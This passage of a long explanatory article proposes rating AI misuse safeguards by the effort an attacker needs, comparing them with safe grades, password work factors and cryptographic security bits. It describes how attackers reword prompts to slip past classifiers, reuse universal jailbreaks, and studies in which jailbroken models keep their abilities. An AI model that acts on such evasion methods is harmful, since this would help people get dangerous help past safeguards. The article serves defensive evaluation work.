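# Measuring the strength of AI misuse safeguards by attacker effort

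## Why protection against an attacker is rated in effort

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop or hinder harmful use of an AI system, such as getting help with a biological weapon or a computer network break-in. Engineers have two established ways to rate the strength of protective measures. In industrial safety, they give the chance that a measure fails when it is needed. For safes, locks and ciphers, where the threat is a person, they give the effort needed to get through, in time, money, skill and equipment. AI safeguards are also meant to stop people, so a rating in effort suits them better, although a failure probability is easier to produce and looks more exact.

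The usual safeguards work at different points. In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that scores the user's request or the model's answer and blocks whatever scores as harmful. Developers also check account holders' identities, watch for suspicious patterns of use and ban offenders. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, defines misuse safeguards a little more narrowly in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, as technical interventions that keep users from getting harmful information or actions from a system.

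A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes an AI system give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work once, on one question. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

### Failure on demand

Suppose a chemical reactor has two barriers against excess pressure. A sensor triggers a valve that cuts off the feed, and if that fails, a mechanical relief valve vents the gas. The pressure climbs too high once a year, and each barrier fails once in every 100 times it is needed (both rates are invented). This failure rate is the barrier's probability of failure on demand, a measure that Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* reserves for safety functions that activate only when required. If the two barriers fail independently, the chance that both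 fail on the same occasion is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The reactor would then explode once in 10,000 years on average.

Industry sorts these probabilities into safety integrity levels. PR electronics, a maker of process instruments, lists level 1 as 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, level 2 as down to 1 in 1,000, level 3 as down to 1 in 10,000 and level 4 as down to 1 in 100,000. Each barrier in the example is at the 1 in 100 limit of level 1, and the two together are at the 1 in 10,000 limit of level 3. To qualify for a level, Engineers Ireland also requires a device to have a high enough safe-failure fraction, which is roughly the share of failures that leave the plant safe or that the device's own diagnostics catch.

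The figure of 1 in 100 depends on how often a device fails and how long the failure goes unnoticed. If a relief valve seizes at random, on average once in 50 years, and nobody notices until the next yearly inspection, it stays seized for half a year on average. The chance that it is seized at any given moment is therefore about 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 100. Inspecting twice a year halves that chance. PR electronics accordingly lists the interval between proof tests, which look for hidden failures, among the main inputs to the calculation.

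All of this depends on the hazard arising independently of the state of the barriers. Pressure, for example, rises for reasons unrelated to whether the relief valve has seized. The two barriers may share a weakness, such as a common power supply or the same careless fitter, and safety engineers look hard for such links. But the calculation assumes that nobody is looking for the moment when the valve is stuck.

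### A classifier under attack

Now suppose that a developer runs a classifier on a large collection of harmful prompts and finds that it misses 1 in 1,000. By the standards of the plant this is a respectable device. If every try were an independent draw with the same chance *p* of a miss, the probability of at least one miss in *n* tries would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this comes to 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker would have an even chance of success after 693 tries and a 95% chance after 2,995. So even under the plant engineer's assumptions, the figure is little reassurance, because an attacker can make many tries quickly. A script that sends one request every three seconds sends 1,000 in 50 minutes, while the reactor took a year to produce one demand.

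However, the assumptions do not hold. A classifier with fixed settings gives the same text the same score every time. Its miss rate is therefore the share of a particular set of prompts that gets past it, rather than a new chance of getting through with each request. An attacker does not have to use prompts from that set. He can vary his wording, see which versions come closer to getting an answer, and drop the rest.

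Once an attacker finds a wording that works, he can reuse it. Suppose he wants answers to 100 harmful questions. If the classifier failed at random, he would need 100,000 tries on average. But if his first success takes 1,000 tries and the same wording then works for four in five of his other requests, he needs only about 1,000 tries for the search and 125 for the answers, which is about 89 times fewer. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general: nearly all the effort goes into the search, which the attacker does only once. If he publishes the wording, the next person needs only the 125 tries. For both of them, the classifier's effective miss rate has risen from 0.1% to 80%. The developer's test result does not reflect this change, though it is still accurate for the prompts in the collection. Reuse also reduces the benefit of a second barrier, because a single wording may pass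 both and the two miss rates can then no longer be multiplied.

The formula can also underestimate how many tries an unskilled attacker needs. A thousand clumsy rewordings of one blocked request resemble each other, so the classifier may well block them all. A miss rate therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the effort needed to break in. It still describes fairly well what happens when people type a harmful request without trying to disguise it, and developers can use it to compare two versions of a classifier on the same prompts. But it does not measure how long a determined person needs to find wording that works.

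### The work factor

Rating protection by an attacker's effort is a much older practice than building safeguards against AI misuse. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed design principles for protecting information in computers. They added one that analysts of physical security already used, which was to compare the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. That effort has become known as the work factor.

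Their example was a four-letter password, of which there are 26⁴, or 456,976. Someone who types each guess at a terminal, at an assumed five seconds apiece, needs more than 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all. A computer that tests a million a second needs less than half a second. The number of guesses is the same in both cases, so it can't measure the password's strength by itself. A protection's strength also depends on the attacker's means, which is why the work factor compares the work an attack requires with the resources the attacker has.

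Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle applied only "imperfectly" to computer systems, one of two they qualified this way according to *Security Design Principles*, Cryptosmith's later summary of their list. They had this doubt because many computer protections have no equivalent of the 456,976 guesses. Systematic trial may be logically impossible, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the system's implementation, and it is very hard to estimate how long either will take.

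This caveat applies to AI because finding a jailbreak is much more like searching for a mistake than trying every possible password. Nobody can list all the wordings an attacker might try, or calculate from a model's design how many they will need. If the effort can be measured at all, someone has to measure it by attacking the system and keeping a record.

### Safe ratings

Safe makers are in the same position. No formula gives the time a burglar needs to get through a steel door, so they hire people to try to break in while being timed. The United States standard, Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (UL 687, 2011), defines classes such as TL-15 and TL-30 for resistance to tools and TRTL-30 for resistance to tools and cutting torches. Testers attack the door and front face in these classes, and also attack the body in classes with the suffix X6.

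The number in a safe's class, such as TL-30, is the net working time in minutes. Safe and Vault Store, a dealer, explains that the clock runs only while tools touch the safe, so a real burglary, with pauses and tool changes, takes far longer. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers work from a list of tools, and the main difference between the TL-15 and TL-30 tests is that they get 30 minutes instead of 15. A TL-30 rating therefore describes effort, since it means that two skilled people with these tools did not get in within 30 minutes of actual work.

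Minutes are a crude unit, though. For a burglar, half an hour with a hand drill in an empty building is very different from half an hour with a loud power tool. ESSA's *Burglary Standard Concepts*, a white paper that draws on more than 50 burglary standards, distinguishes rating by time alone from what it calls the risk concept, which accounts for a tool's noise, the risk of using it and the knowledge it requires, and expresses the total in units.

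The European standard EN 1143-1 follows the risk concept. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition. One resistance unit is the resistance that results from one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. The coefficient is a rate per minute, and it is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes make detection more likely. The basic value is a fixed charge for the trouble of obtaining the tool, bringing it to the site and knowing how to use it. After a successful attack the testers calculate

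resistance value = (operating minutes × highest coefficient of any tool used) + sum of basic values

and round up to the next whole number. The table works this through for two attacks. The coefficients and basic values come from the standard, while the choice of tools and the times are invented.

| | Heavy hammer drill with carbide bit | Small hand drill with steel bit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 9.2 minutes | 23.8 minutes |
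| Coefficient | 10 per minute | 5 per minute |
| Time × coefficient | 92 | 119 |
| Basic values | 25 + 3 | 0 + 1 |
| Resistance value | 120 units | 120 units |

The quick, loud attack and the slow, quiet one get the same rating. A value of 120 is the minimum for complete access to a Grade III safe. The standard defines complete access as, for example, making a hole that a round block 350 millimetres across fits through, or removing the door. Grade III also requires at least 80 units for partial access, which means a hole that admits a block 125 millimetres across. The scale for safes runs from 30 units at Grade 0 to 1,350 for complete access at Grade X.

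Much of the value of such a rating comes from the testing rules. The testers see the technical drawings, may make exploratory attempts, and must choose the attack they think most likely to give the lowest score, so strength in places an attacker would avoid does not raise the grade. An abandoned attempt still counts as one of the required tests. The rules forbid picking or manipulating the lock, which the standard leaves to a separate classification of locks, so a resistance grade covers only forced entry. The introduction to the standard notes that results depend on the team's skill and that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than tests.

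The scheme remains in use. EVS's *Secure storage units* (2019), the Estonian entry for the standard, shows a newer edition in force since May 2019, and the safe maker Wertheim still lists the same thresholds for Grades I to III. Wertheim also gives the sum that goes with each grade. For Grade III, it is €200,000 without an intruder alarm and €400,000 with one, because the delay provided by the same safe is worth more when somebody will respond.

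Safes differ from AI safeguards in how much effort a repeat attack takes. A burglar who has drilled through one safe must drill again to open the next. He may know better where to drill, but each safe still takes most of the 120 units. A jailbreak can take a great deal of effort to find and almost none to reuse. A single figure for an AI safeguard is therefore ambiguous unless it is labeled as the effort to find a jailbreak or the effort to reuse one.

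### Who attacks AI safeguards for a living

The counterpart of the safe-testing team is the red team, a group that a developer or an outside body engages to attack a system so that its weaknesses can be measured and repaired. The name comes from military exercises. For AI safeguards, red teamers typically try to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The AI Security Institute proposes that developers use this work not only to find faults but also to estimate how much effort malicious people need to evade the safeguards. Because testing everything at once is often impractical, the institute describes testing the components separately and then combining the results.

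In a penetration test, an organisation authorises specialists to break into its computer systems within an agreed scope and period and report the holes they find. The customer usually wants the holes closed and may have little interest in how many hours each one took. A red team can also report holes without recording the effort involved. Its report then works as a repair list but is of little use as a rating, like a safe test that records that the testers got in but not how long they took.

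In a bug bounty, an organisation pays any outsider who reports a genuine flaw, instead of hiring a team to look for flaws. A jailbreak bounty applies this to AI models. It draws on people the developer would never have thought to hire, and it can stay open for as long as the model is in use. The AI Security Institute suggests using such a programme, or continuous evaluation, as an ongoing signal of risk after release. A bounty measures effort less cleanly than a timed test, because the organiser sees the successful reports but not the time others spent on failed attempts.

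## Stating who attacks, for what, and in which unit

Before a red team can measure the effort it takes to get past a safeguard, the developer has to decide whose effort counts and what counts as getting past. "Our model is hard to jailbreak" settles neither. It could mean that a hobbyist gives up after an evening or that a team of specialists needs a month, and no test could prove it wrong. A testable version might run as follows (every number is invented):

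> On 1 October 2026, a person with a biology degree, $10,000 and no jailbreaking experience has at most a 5% chance of getting usable answers to 80 of 100 set questions about biological weapons within 40 hours of work. The person uses one ordinary paid account at a time, and the developer bans any account after three blocked requests.

This is an effort claim, a statement that a given attacker needs at least a given effort to reach a given goal, under stated conditions and on a stated date. Besides the number 40, it has seven parts: the attacker, the attacker's access to the system, the goal, the unit of effort, the chance of success, the conditions of detection and the date.

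A change in any of these conditions can change the figure. If the same person gets hold of a business account with relaxed classifiers, he may need only an hour. If the developer stops banning accounts, the attacker can send a thousand variations from one account instead of having to keep opening new ones, which takes time and may expose him. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak on 2 October, the claim may be out of date within a day.

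### The attacker

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute proposes that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve. A developer can turn a rule from its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The institute also thinks it valuable for developers to state which threat actors they have in mind and what they assume about them.

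Without those additions, the requirement is of little use for measurement. Taken literally, a duty to prevent all users from doing something fails as soon as one person succeeds once, whether that took a minute or a year. It also makes no distinction between a bored teenager and an intelligence service. The institute covers other parts of an effort claim in its later steps. It says developers should list their safeguards and distinguish those that prevent threat actors from gaining access from those that stop people who already have it. Developers should also plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear.

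The obvious place for a developer to name its attacker is its safety framework, the document that matches dangerous capabilities to required protections. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, asks OpenAI to discuss which threats and actors it plans to withstand and which it does not, an idea the reviewer credits to Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models, and recommends that developers report robustness in a standard form. If two developers each report "40 hours" but one tested with students and the other with professionals, readers learn little about whose safeguards are stronger.

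*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, contains the most detailed public scale of attackers, though it addresses a related problem. It defines five classes of operation by people, time, money and starting position, which RAND drew up in consultation with experts.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
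| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources |
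| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

The definitions take precedence over the names, and each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. Class 3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher at the company, who have far less money than a syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two because robust defence against either requires about the same investment.

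RAND also rated how likely a single operation in each class was to carry out each of 38 kinds of attack, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%). The chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 89% of the time. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, so a developer making a claim about a class of attacker should also state how many such operations it expects.

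However, RAND wrote the five classes for the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model without restrictions. It excluded misuse through legitimate access. Its later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the classes to another secrecy problem, protecting research knowledge.

RAND's classes fit misuse much less well than theft. The expertise in the lower three is in information security, while someone who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon needs enough biology to tell a good answer from a bad one. A misuser also starts with an account, whereas a thief has to get into the company's systems. A budget of $1,000 buys a thief little but pays for a long run of queries. A developer can specify people, time, money and starting position together, as RAND does, but it has to write new descriptions of the skills and access.

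### The goal

An attacker may want one answer, answers to most questions in a domain, or help that is good enough to act on. A single answer is the easiest goal to test and usually the least alarming, because one fact may well be in a textbook. An attacker with a long project needs many answers, so testers look for universal jailbreaks.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who is a novice with less than $30,000. It defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as one that turns any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. The paper's hypothetical developer also grades answers instead of counting them, from 0 for no help to 1 for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards.

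Evaluators who grade answers must still choose how to combine the grades. A total of 50 points on 100 questions could mean 50 complete answers or 100 half-useful ones, and neither may be enough for a person who needs every step of a procedure to work. The sample claim at the start of this section avoids this problem by requiring 80 answers that each meet a threshold for usefulness, though someone has to set that threshold.

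The bar matters because a model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily answer well. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the difference. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they used harmless questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse them, either by instruction or by further training. Then they applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked whether the answers were right. They define

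jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before,

where "before" is the accuracy of the original model, which had no reason to refuse, and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered at all.

The tax varied widely between jailbreaks. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8 right answers in 100, while others barely reduced it. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own refusal training and reworded the problems to mention harmful topics. Some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

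A tester who counts every non-refusal as a success will underestimate the effort needed by an attacker who wants correct answers, since the attacker may have to discard the first jailbreak that works and look for one that reduces the model's accuracy less. Nikolić and colleagues found that this loss of accuracy, the "jailbreak tax", was about as high in the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, as in the smaller ones. This gives developers some reason to hope that attackers will always face this extra work.

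More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models using five sets of biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers and bounty hunters. For each jailbreak, the researchers kept the best score from ten ways of asking the question, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) with maximum-length reasoning.

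This is partly because many jailbreaks disguise the question, and weaker models often failed to understand it. That may also explain some of the disagreement with the earlier study. The Llama models differed less on the test questions than their sizes suggest, with the smallest getting 69.5% of the biology questions right and the largest 82.8%. The two studies also used different jailbreaks, and only the newer one took the best of ten approaches, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

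The average also hides the case that matters most for an effort claim, an attacker who can run an attack that barely reduces the model's accuracy. The strongest automated attack that Zhu and colleagues tested reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and it evaded the deployed classifiers on 92 to 100% of a small set of harmful prompts, depending on the model.

The study covers only one family of models, its conclusions depend on results on harmless questions carrying over to harmful ones, and most of its jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers. The loss was larger on questions that need more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model carries out a job over many steps. So the tax has not disappeared for every kind of help. Still, the researchers advise against counting it as protection unless somebody has measured it for the particular model,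 jailbreak and task, even though they all work at Anthropic, which would gain from counting it. Their advice seems right, because a developer who counts on a 30% loss today may find most of it gone with the next model, even if nobody has changed the safeguards.

### Effort as a distribution

Two people with the same training and budget will not take equally long to find a jailbreak, and one person may be lucky this week and not the next, so effort is a random quantity. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) models it with mathematics from reliability theory, where the random quantity is the time until a device fails. The paper replaces time with the attacker's effort because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Time on the system is also a poor measure of effort when an attacker practises on a different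 system beforehand or offers a bribe, which takes no time and works better the larger it is.

Let *E* be the effort needed for the next breach. Littlewood and colleagues define the security function

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

which is the chance that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort *e*. The sample claim above amounts to *R*(40 hours) ≥ 0.95. They also define a hazard rate, *h*(*e*) = *f*(*e*)/*R*(*e*), where *f* is the probability density of *E*. It gives the rate at which attackers who have not yet succeeded do so with a little more effort. *E* refers to the first breach through a particular weakness, not to its reuse.

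In the simplest case the hazard rate is constant, so an attacker who has not yet succeeded is as likely to succeed in the hundredth hour as in the first. Then *R*(*e*) = exp(−*e*/*m*), where *m* is the mean effort. The table compares two invented populations with the same mean, one with a constant hazard rate and one mixed.

| | All attackers average 200 hours | Half average 20 hours, half 380 |
|---|---|---|
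| Mean | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Median (half have succeeded) | 139 hours | 44 hours |
| 5% have succeeded | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Fastest of 100, on average | 2 hours | 23 minutes |

A developer who published only the mean would give the two systems the same rating, although one attacker in 20 gets into the second within two hours. Even in the first population, the fastest 5% of attackers succeed within about a twentieth of the mean time.

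Which figure to use depends on the decision. If one successful attack could kill many people, the developer should set its requirement at the 5% point or lower. If 20 people a year each spend 10 hours attacking the first system, the developer should expect about one of them to succeed, which the mean of 200 hours does not show.

The minimum time is the figure to use when planning how fast to respond, especially when the first person to succeed may publish the method. But it depends on how many people try. If the first population had 1,000 attackers instead of 100, its fastest attacker would need 12 minutes on average, so a minimum can't be interpreted without the number of attackers.

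The median works well for comparing two versions of a classifier with the same testers. One tester who takes ten times as long as the rest barely changes it, and the developer can calculate it as long as more than half of the testers get in. The mean has neither advantage, but it is the right figure when totals matter, as in budgeting for a test that runs until every tester succeeds, or estimating the average effort per success where the harm is small and frequent, as with spam.

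Real attackers are unlikely to have a constant hazard rate. Littlewood and colleagues point out that attackers learn about the system, give up lines of attack that look exhausted and invent new ones that neither they nor the owner had imagined. Attackers who share what they learn also differ from the same number working alone. In the mixed population, the hazard rate falls from 2.6% an hour at the start to 0.3% after 100 hours, although no individual has become less skilled. By then nearly all of the skilled half have succeeded, leaving mostly the slow ones. A developer who looked only at the later hours would greatly overestimate the safeguard's strength.

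The owner and the attacker will also hold different beliefs about *R*. The owner knows the system better but doesn't know what the attacker will try, and the attacker doesn't know whether his plans will work. Littlewood and colleagues therefore give each a separate security function. For AI safeguards, the difference matters for deterrence, because a person decides whether to start an attack based on his beliefs, and a test measures only what happens after he starts.

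### The unit

Littlewood and colleagues treated effort as a proxy for several factors, including money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. A test needs a more definite unit, but each of the usual ones captures only part of effort.

Hours of expert work are the most natural unit for a red team and the closest to the minutes used to rate safes. They leave out what the expert already knew, so someone who has spent two years breaking other models may need only an afternoon to break a new one. Hours are also ambiguous when people work in parallel or leave a program running overnight. Forty people working at the same time for one hour spend 40 hours of labour, but the developer has only one hour to notice them.

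A dollar figure can combine labour, computing time and accounts, and a developer can compare it with an attacker's budget. But the cost of an attack depends on who carries it out. RAND gives the example of a certain kind of web browser flaw, estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. For a state that maintains a stock of such tools and uses them repeatedly, one more attack costs far less. Measuring effort in dollars also assumes that money can buy whatever the attacker lacks. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, 40 hours of a jailbreaking expert's time costs $4,000, but a would-be poisoner with $4,000 may not find an expert who will take the job and keep quiet about it.

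The developer can count queries exactly in its own logs, and the count matters most where every query risks a ban. But it is a poor measure of work, because a script can send thousands of queries with little effort, while a person may think for a day before sending one. An attacker who practises on another company's model also leaves no record of those queries in the developer's logs.

Skill does not add up the way hours and dollars do, because an attacker either has a given level of skill or lacks it. Ten novices may never find what one expert finds. A claim that names only the skill required, such as "only a specialist could do this", omits how long the specialist would need.

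A developer can combine these units into one score, but must then choose conversion rates, such as how many queries equal an hour of an expert's time, and reasonable people will disagree about them. Testers should therefore record hours, spending, queries and each attacker's background separately, so that readers who prefer other rates can recalculate the score.

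## Setting the required level and its margin: security bits in cryptography

Cryptographers avoid most of these conversion problems because an attack on a cipher consists largely of repeating one operation, such as trying a key. They count the operations and write the number as a power of two. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) give the usual definition in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*: an algorithm has a security level of *s* bits if breaking it takes 2^*s* operations. They wrote the document for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US federal government's cryptographic standards.

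The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American federal cipher from 1977, has a key of 56 ones and zeros. There are therefore

2^56 = 72,057,594,037,927,936

possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16. An attacker who tries them in turn will, on average, find the right one halfway through. At one billion keys a second, that takes

(2^56 ÷ 2) ÷ 10^9 ≈ 36 million seconds,

or about 417 days. One more bit doubles the time to 834 days, and ten more multiply it by 1,024, to about 1,170 years. The table shows the average search time at a billion tries a second and for an attacker who is a million times faster.

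| Security level | 10^9 tries a second | 10^15 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 417 days | 36 seconds |
| 64 bits | 292 years | 2.6 hours |
| 80 bits | 19 million years | 19 years |
| 112 bits | 8.2 × 10^16 years | 82 billion years |
| 128 bits | 5.4 × 10^21 years | 5.4 × 10^15 years |

A millionfold gain in the attacker's speed offsets only 20 bits of security. The defender can add those bits back with a somewhat longer key, which makes encryption only slightly more work.

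An attacker can always find a key by trying every possibility, so key length limits the security level. The level depends on the best known attack. RSA, a common method for agreeing on secret keys and signing documents, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Factoring takes far less work than trying every key, so Regenscheid (2026) lists RSA with a 3,072-bit key at only 128 bits. A signature method based on elliptic curves, which relies on a different mathematical problem, reaches the same level with a 256-bit key.

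A level in bits also may not show how the work is split between the first break and later ones. Suppose that many DES users encrypt the same known text. An attacker can do roughly a full search's worth of work, or 2^56 operations, in advance and store part of the results in a large table. Finding each key then takes roughly 2^37 operations, or about three minutes at a billion a second. Similarly, a jailbreak takes far more effort to find than to reuse.

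### How cheaper computing wore down DES

DES lost its margin mainly because trying a key became cheaper. A 1977 workshop report from the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, recorded experts' estimates of what a machine for finding DES keys would cost. An earlier workshop had estimated that such a machine would cost at least $72 million, be ready in 1990, take about 20 hours to try every key and probably fail. One participant expected a machine to cost about $200 million and find one key a day. Others claimed that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. The general response was that the key was still long enough for money transfers and other economic data.

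A tenfold fall in cost every five years reduces the margin by about two bits every three years, even though the cipher and the number of keys stay the same.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, announced that it had built such a machine in less than a year for less than $250,000. The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips. EFF wanted to refute American officials who had claimed that reading one DES message would take months on computer networks worth millions of dollars. In a public contest, the machine tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers.

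EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, because the machine could cover only about a quarter of the keys in that time. An average search would have taken 4.7 days. Even so, twelve such machines could have tried every key in about 19 hours for at most $3 million, a 24th of the $72 million estimate. If that estimate was a 1990 price, the price fell at a rate not far from the claimed one, which gives a factor of 40 over eight years. EFF (1999) reported that in January 1999 a worldwide team whose computers included EFF's machine reached 240 billion keys a second and found another key in nearly 23 hours.

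The 1998 machine could also be run secretly in a private room. In EFF's announcement, Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, observed that nobody can hide a vast collaboration over the internet, so nobody can use one against real secrets. The 1998 result therefore opened the attack to people who needed secrecy, even though it used the same search method as the earlier record.

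Diffie (1998) also predicted that people would go on using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment that relied on it. EFF cited a count of 747 products with DES, which made up between a third and half of the market for encryption products. Moody and colleagues estimate that a new standard can take 10 to 20 years to reach full use. A margin therefore has to hold until the last important user replaces the old protection, which may be long after experts stop trusting it.

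### What a better attack can do

A security level can also fall suddenly when somebody finds an attack that needs fewer operations. SHA-1, a hash function from 1995, lost its margin this way over 25 years. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and people who sign a document digitally sign its fingerprint. If an attacker can produce two messages with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

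SHA-1 fingerprints are 160 bits long. An attacker who knows nothing about how the function works can compute fingerprints until two of them match. Because every new fingerprint can match any earlier one, this takes only about 2^80 computations rather than 2^160, so SHA-1 was designed to provide 80 bits of security against collisions. Leurent and Peyrin report in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* that researchers described an attack in 2004 that would take an estimated 2^69 computations, but that the first actual collision came only in 2017, on a large cluster of graphics processors.

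In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin carried out a more dangerous version of the attack, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two messages begins. They made two identity certificates in different names with the same fingerprint, so a signature on one was also valid for the other. The computation took two months on 900 rented graphics processors and cost $75,000, though they estimated it could be done for $45,000. It needed about 2^63.4 operations, roughly 100,000 times fewer than the design level. By then, a plain collision cost about $11,000.

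A wide margin can absorb a loss of this size. A hash function with 256-bit fingerprints starts with 128 bits of security against collisions, and a loss as large as SHA-1's would leave it with 111 bits.

No margin would have been enough for SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was meant to withstand quantum computers. It was based on a 2011 design, and NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its selection process on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023). Within a month, Castryck and Decru had broken it. Their paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, reports recovering a key for the smallest proposed version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, took less than five minutes to solve a smaller version for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

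Larger keys did little to protect SIKE against the new attack. SIKE depends on a prime number, *p*, which is 434 bits long in the smallest proposed version and 751 bits long in the largest. The best general attack known before 2022 took about *p*^(1/4) operations on an ordinary computer, so the largest version required about 2^79 times as many operations as the smallest. The new attack took 20 hours and 37 minutes on the largest version, only 20 times as long as on the smallest.

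The attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before the SIKE design appeared. Years without a successful attack are therefore weaker evidence of security if the people who know the relevant mathematics haven't been looking for an attack.

### Adding up the margin

One way to choose a security level is to allow for both kinds of loss. At Leurent and Peyrin's estimated price, $45,000 bought about 2^63.5 computations in 2020. An attacker with $45 billion, a million times as much, could buy about 2^83. Suppose that the protection must last 30 years and that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, as some people at the DES workshop claimed. The same budget would then buy about 2^103 computations, a gain of another 20 bits.

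A 128-bit cipher would have 25 bits left as a reserve against better attacks, enough to absorb a loss like SHA-1's of about 17 bits, but a 112-bit cipher would have only 9. The budget and the period are invented, and someone protecting a week's sales figures could choose much smaller ones. The calculation is still useful because it separates the margin for a fairly predictable trend from the margin for surprises.

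### How NIST retires a level

NIST uses judgments of this kind to set dates. In the scheme that Moody and colleagues describe, an "acceptable" algorithm may be used under the relevant guidance. A "deprecated" one may still be used, but it carries some risk that the data's owner must weigh. A "disallowed" one may no longer be used for the stated purpose. A "legacy use" one may be used only to read or check data that was protected earlier.

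SHA-1 is an example of how the 80-bit level was retired. NIST deprecated it in 2011 and barred it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, about three years before anyone produced a collision. Many users waited for a collision, and Leurent and Peyrin found that much software still accepted SHA-1 signatures in 2020. They blame the slow change partly on how long it took for a collision to appear and partly on the cost of switching.

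The 112-bit level is due to be phased out next, as are public-key methods of any strength that a quantum computer could break, including RSA and elliptic curves. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports the dates in the table, which come from the 2024 draft by Moody and colleagues and from Executive Order 14412 of June 2026.

| Protection | Date | Source of the date |
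|---|---|---|
| 112-bit ciphers and hash functions | Disallowed in 2030 | 2024 draft |
| 112-bit public-key methods | Deprecated from 2031 | 2024 draft |
| All quantum-vulnerable public-key methods | Disallowed after 2035 | 2024 draft |
| The same, for key agreement in the most important federal systems | Replaced by the end of 2030 | Executive order |
| The same, for signatures in those systems | Replaced by the end of 2031 | Executive order |
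| Ciphers and hash functions of 128 bits or more | No end date | 2024 draft |

NIST had planned to disallow 112-bit public-key methods in 2031. It later decided only to deprecate them, because organisations will have to replace them with quantum-resistant methods anyway, and two changes in quick succession would waste effort. According to Encryption Consulting, a vendor, a separate draft from October 2024 would raise the general minimum from 112 to 128 bits.

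According to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, the executive order brought the most urgent deadlines forward by four to five years. In October 2026 NIST published guidance for meeting them. Coker reports that the guidance also sets out how long less critical systems may keep conventional encryption, so the 2024 draft's dates for those systems may have changed.

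### Planning for quantum computers

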